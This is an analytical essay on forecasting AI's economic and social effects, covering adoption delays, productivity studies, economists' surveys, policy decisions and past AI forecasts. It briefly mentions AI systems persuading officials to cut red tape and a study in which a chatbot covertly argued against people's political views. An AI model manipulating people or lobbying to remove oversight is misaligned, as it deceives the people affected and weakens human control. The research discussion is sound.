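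In some fields, outcomes take so long to appear that any test of an AI system is out of date by the time it finishes. The Swedish screening trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 but published its full results in 2026, because the researchers had to wait for cancers that appeared between screenings. By then, the software it tested was about five years old. Similar delays affect teaching methods, prison sentencing, town planning and the choice of research directions. Developers also can't easily train a model on outcomes that arrive a decade later, so AI may improve more slowly in these fields.

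### What a missing test means

The lack of a test is not evidence for or against AI being able to do a task, so a forecaster who learns only that nobody has tested it should keep the probability they had before. A benchmark exists because someone had the money, the interest and a way to grade the answers, and none of this depends much on whether a model could do the task.

How much a failed test should change a forecast depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that a model can do a certain job. If a quick test would reveal the ability 60% of the time when the model has it, and never when it doesn't, a failure should lower the forecast to 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%. If a thorough test would reveal it 95% of the time, a failure should lower the forecast to about 5%. The tests of GPT-3 with ordinary prompts turned out to be quick ones, although they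 may have looked thorough in early 2022.

The sceptics' argument that somebody would have noticed by now if AI were good at a job is strong for programming, where millions of people try new models within days and post the results. It is weaker where few people have tried AI or the law has kept them from trying, and it doesn't help in judging a model released last month. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they assume AI will soon do an untested job because it did so well on jobs that were easy to test. Until someone tests the job itself, a better guide is how closely it resembles jobs with known results in how people can check the work, what data exist and how serious a mistake would be.

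## Adoption, politics and company decisions

Whether and when people use a new AI capability depends on the decisions of companies, regulators and workers. A forecaster who extends a capability trend usually also assumes that people will keep making these decisions as they did before. Such decisions can take a long time, as they did with past technologies, but governments and companies can also change course quickly, as they did in 2026.

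### Why electric motors took 40 years to pay off

The economist Paul David (1990) compared the slow payoff from computers in the 1980s with the earlier delay in electrifying American factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach 50%. Far-sighted engineers already expected electricity to transform factories, but David wrote that an observer in 1900 could have seen electric generators "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

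David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe the new layout that factories needed to benefit fully from electric motors. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from heavy overhead shafts and belts. Owners who kept their old plants often used each electric motor to turn a shaft for a whole group of machines, which limited the gains. In the 1920s, new plants gave each machine its own motor. Without the shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could make changes without stopping the others.

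For about three decades before 1919, output in American manufacturing grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5% a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Better engineering was only part of the cause. Electricity prices fell sharply after new state rules freed power companies from regulation by individual towns and let them build regional networks. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages rose by 50–70% within about a decade, which helped to change how factories hired and organised workers. To predict when the surge would come, a forecaster in 1900 would have had to foresee the war and the change in immigration policy as well as the development of the electric motor.

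### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect very large effects, but over decades. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws adjust. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the rest.

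Safety is one limit on how fast AI is adopted. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Other limits apply even where mistakes are harmless. Much of what employees know isn't written down, so an AI system may have to learn the work separately in each company. Some knowledge about people can come only from experiments on people, which societies restrict.

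Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but he cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. He thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most, and that AI companies face few obstacles to using their own models. Once those models are far more capable than people, he expects them to help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. He also rejects the claim that learning from experience must be slow. He notes that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours.

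Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a better model can't overcome limits outside it, such as a law or a shortage of trial patients. They also dispute the figures on doctors. A majority of American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

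The two sides disagree mainly about which obstacles intelligence can remove. AI appears to have sped up research at AI companies considerably by late 2026, which supports Alexander's view. Most of the economy still looks much as it did in 2025, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

Some delays also end sooner than either side's argument implies. Almost a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models jumped. Legal limits can change too. Narayanan and Kapoor count the European Union's AI Act among the rules that slow risky uses, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National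 Law Review.

### From lines of code to finished software

Programming is the best place to look for delays, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by combining public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026. The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did next.

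Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains were much smaller for finished software.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no AI tools) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
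| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and his co-authors explain the pattern by how poorly AI's output replaces human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that one can't replace the other at all. If code X and human effort H, such as reviewing and testing, had equal weight, a single stage of production would follow

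Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With H fixed at 1, doubling the code raises output Y by 21%. Multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Forecasters who track how fast AI writes code are therefore following something that soon has little effect on output, while a small improvement in reviewing would raise output a lot.

More software doesn't always lead to more use. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the economists checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be low quality, or people may need time to find them. The marketplaces also don't include software that companies write for themselves, where AI may be more useful.

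The study matched developers but didn't assign tools at random, so its estimated gains could be too high if people adopted a tool just as they were starting a busy project. It found no sign of this in developers' activity before adoption, and it used the adoption of ordinary coding tools as a check. The published figures also predate the models of autumn 2026. If newer agents can review code reliably, the bottleneck could move to a later stage, such as finding customers, and releases could rise quickly with little warning in earlier data.

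### How much work AI assists

The essay on normal technology cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. TechInformed reports that in January and February 2026, 43% of workers used it on the job and it accounted for 5.2% of working hours.

Todd reports that most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to assist 4% of work by the end of 2025, and puts the actual figure at 5.7%. These surveys ask workers to report their own use, and the difference between 5.7% and the slightly later 5.2% gives an idea of how precise they are. A forecast that differs from the survey result by less than a percentage point may therefore be correct.

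The panel's experts expect 18% by the end of 2030, and getting there from 5.2% would take growth of about 30% a year. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, reports that the share of working hours employees say AI saves them rose from 1.6% in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026, an increase of about a third. The experts' forecast therefore implies growth close to the recent pace of this related measure. If workers had spent all of the extra saved time producing more, it would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth that year, but they may have spent some of it on longer breaks or on checking what the AI wrote.

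Use is also thinly spread. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that at least 20% of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of job tasks. These figures could mean that growth will continue for years as occasional users become regular ones, or that many workers have tried AI and found only a few uses for it.

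### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants first forecast how the American economy would develop, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability.

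On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, including a 14% chance of rapid progress. Yet their median forecast for economic growth was hardly different from recent growth.

| Measure | 2025 | Economists' median for 2050 | Median for 2050 after rapid AI progress | 80% range after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
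| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 45.5–61% |

The economists attributed their caution to the slow adoption of earlier technologies, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power. They expected AI to cause about half of the fall in labour force participation after rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, puts that half at 10 million jobs. The range for growth includes very different societies. An economy that grew by 1% a year would be 28% larger after 25 years, while one that grew by 7% would be more than five times as large.

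Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in their survey about AI's long-run economic effects came from different views of what rapid AI progress would do to the economy, rather than how likely such progress is. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5% after rapid progress and 2.5% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%. Their overall forecasts are 2.57% and 2.70%. Now suppose both give it a 14% chance, but one expects growth of 1% after rapid progress and the other 7%. Their forecasts are 2.3% and 3.1%, about six times as far apart.

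The survey's method probably exaggerates the result for 2050. Its scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the next 20 years open, so two people who imagine different AI systems in 2045 would count as disagreeing about economics. But much of the economists' disagreement predates the survey. Published estimates of AI's contribution to annual productivity growth run from about 0.07 percentage points (Daron Acemoglu) to as much as 1.3 (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel). Over ten years, the lower figure adds less than 1% to productivity and the higher one adds about 14%. The estimates differ largely because economists make different assumptions about how many tasks companies can profitably automate, so even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities wouldn't settle which is closer.

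### Decisions that change the path

Governments can change who gets to use computing power. On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese AI companies had been renting such chips in other countries because export controls barred them from importing the best ones. The Business Times reported in November, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

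A trend line fitted to Moonshot's past models contains no information about the rule. Even someone who had predicted the rule would have to guess how many licences officials will grant, how strictly they will enforce it and how soon Chinese chips can fill the gap. The estimate also comes from unnamed sources, and a company has an interest in how much others think a rule will hurt it.

Local authorities also affect how people use AI. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on student use of generative AI (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Education Week, September 2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers all students. Students can still use AI at home, so a ban may change where they use it more than how much. But a company that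 planned to sell tutoring software to schools has lost two of its largest potential customers, however well its software teaches.

Companies decide which models to release. METR's time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 was for public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that kept its best model private for six months would have a time horizon about three times as long as that of the best public model. Forecasting questions usually depend on public results, so an accurate forecast of AI's abilities can be counted as wrong if a company holds a model back.

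The largest decision would be to slow AI development deliberately. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, but only if there is no deliberate slowdown, a condition that headlines usually omit. If, for example, the chance is 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one, a 20% chance of a slowdown makes the overall chance 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%. An even chance of a slowdown makes it 40%, so the outcome becomes unlikely even though nobody's view of the technology has changed.

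Sarma and colleagues recommend openly stating the conditions a forecast depends on. A government told that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether its own actions could change that. They would rather ask how timelines shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. Such forecasts are more useful to the people making the choices, but harder to score, because only one of the options is ever chosen.

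### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten more years, taking chips from roughly 64 components to 65,000. In 1975, he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years, which became known as Moore's law.

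The chip industry then turned the forecast into a plan. Making a better chip takes new printing machines, materials, design software and testing equipment, which come from different companies. A company that makes printing machines doesn't want to spend years on a new one if the materials won't be ready. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps that set out what each part of the process would have to achieve and by when. Every supplier could then invest assuming the others would be ready, and each chip maker expected its rivals to keep to the schedule.

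Anyone who used Moore's law in 1995 to forecast the chips of 2005 was forecasting what thousands of engineers had already agreed to attempt. Their work helped make the forecast true, but only within the limits of physics and money. Intel planned to sell a new generation of chips, called 10-nanometre, in about 2016 but didn't make them in large numbers until 2019. The industry published the last roadmap in its original series in 2016.

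AI investment works in a similar way. Companies expect more computing power to bring better models, based on scaling laws and benchmark trends, so they order chips and build data centres, which provide the computing power that the trend requires. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on such long-term investments in 2025, about 1.31% of American economic output, according to TechInformed. Lenders finance part of the construction because they trust forecasts of AI revenue. If they came to expect a slowdown, they would lend less, companies would buy fewer chips, and models would probably improve more slowly.

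A simple formula shows what this does to a forecaster's record. Suppose that companies read a trusted forecast of next year's AI spending, F, and then spend, in billions of dollars,

S = 200 + 0.5F

Suppose companies would spend $400 billion if forecasts had no influence on them. A forecast of $400 billion comes exactly true. A forecast of $600 billion leads them to spend $500 billion, so it misses by $100 billion instead of $200 billion. Forecasters whom companies listen to therefore look more accurate than their understanding justifies, and their success is weaker evidence that the technology itself is predictable.

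Warnings can instead make the predicted event less likely. Suppose the risk of some AI accident is 20% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts, and the government acts only when forecasters put the risk at 10% or more. If they publish a forecast of 5%, the government does nothing and the risk is 20%, but if they publish 20%, it acts and the risk falls to 5%. No single published number can be right, so to be accurate the forecaster has to give both the risk if the government acts and the risk if it doesn't.

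Predictions of AI disasters are hard to judge afterwards. If a feared accident doesn't happen, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have helped to prevent the accident. Observers can sometimes tell which by checking whether any government or company changed its behaviour. If none did, the forecaster can't fairly claim to have prevented the accident.

### Testing the record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

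Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best AI forecasters are losing their advantage. They did well by taking trend lines seriously when others thought the predictions sounded like science fiction. But AI's development increasingly depends on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture, which these forecasters have a worse record of predicting. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*.

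The table lists the predictions that Nardo picks out, counting the first five as right and the last four as wrong.

| Prediction in 2021 | Outcome, according to Nardo | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then become agents | Right | Technology |
| The largest training run in 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Right | Technology |
| By 2023, revenue can pay for training runs costing over $100 million | Right | Business |
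| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Right | Technology and everyday use |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Right | Culture and company policy |
| AI propaganda surges | Smaller than he feared | Politics |
| The internet splits into separate ideological versions | Did not happen | Politics and culture |
| AI censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Did not happen as predicted | Politics and culture |
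| AI persuasion shifts people's political views | He was "probably just wrong" | Politics |

Kokotajlo has accepted much of this. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, he conceded in a podcast that his predictions about social effects had mostly pointed in the wrong direction, while those about the technology were "eerily accurate".

However, the contrast depends on how the predictions are sorted. Nardo calls the first five "mostly technical". If the five successes had fallen at random among the nine predictions, the chance that they would be exactly those five is 1 in 126. But three of those five concern business, everyday use or company policy at least as much as technology. If only the first two count as technical, the chance that both would be right by luck is 28%. Nine predictions from one author, chosen after the outcomes were known, can't establish a general rule.

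The failures do share a pattern that supports Nardo. Kokotajlo often foresaw what AI would be able to do but overestimated how strongly society would react. Persuasion is the clearest case. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against people's opinions on an economic policy for eight weeks, and those opinions moved by only about one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21 points. The political effect of AI persuasion therefore depends on whether people are willing to argue with a chatbot.

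*AI 2027* has also made wrong predictions outside technology. It predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. It also underestimated revenue, putting the leading AI company's annualised figure at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion, according to Todd. Overestimating society's response therefore can't explain all of its errors.

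Superforecasters and the public, by contrast, did worst on AI's abilities but were right about its small economic effects so far. Assuming little economic change has worked until now, but that assumption will fail when the economy does change. Nardo's claim therefore applies to people who expected rapid progress. Their method gave them an advantage on benchmarks but gives them none on questions such as whether job losses will cause a political backlash or whether tensions over Taiwan will interrupt the chip supply.

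Nardo also points out that *AI 2027*, which a team wrote looking two years ahead, gives broad ranges and two different endings, while the 2021 story, which Kokotajlo wrote alone in a weekend, gives a single path over five years. Nardo takes this as a sign that AI has become harder to predict. It could equally mean that Kokotajlo became more careful. The 2021 story looks precise because it gives only one path, but a careful forecaster at the time would have attached wide ranges to it.

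The two endings differ in whether AI companies coordinate to slow down, which is a decision people have to make. Nardo's impression is that the group's models take the political response as given instead of predicting it. Two readers who accept every technical assumption behind the 2027 date can therefore disagree about whether to expect it, if only one of them thinks governments will step in.
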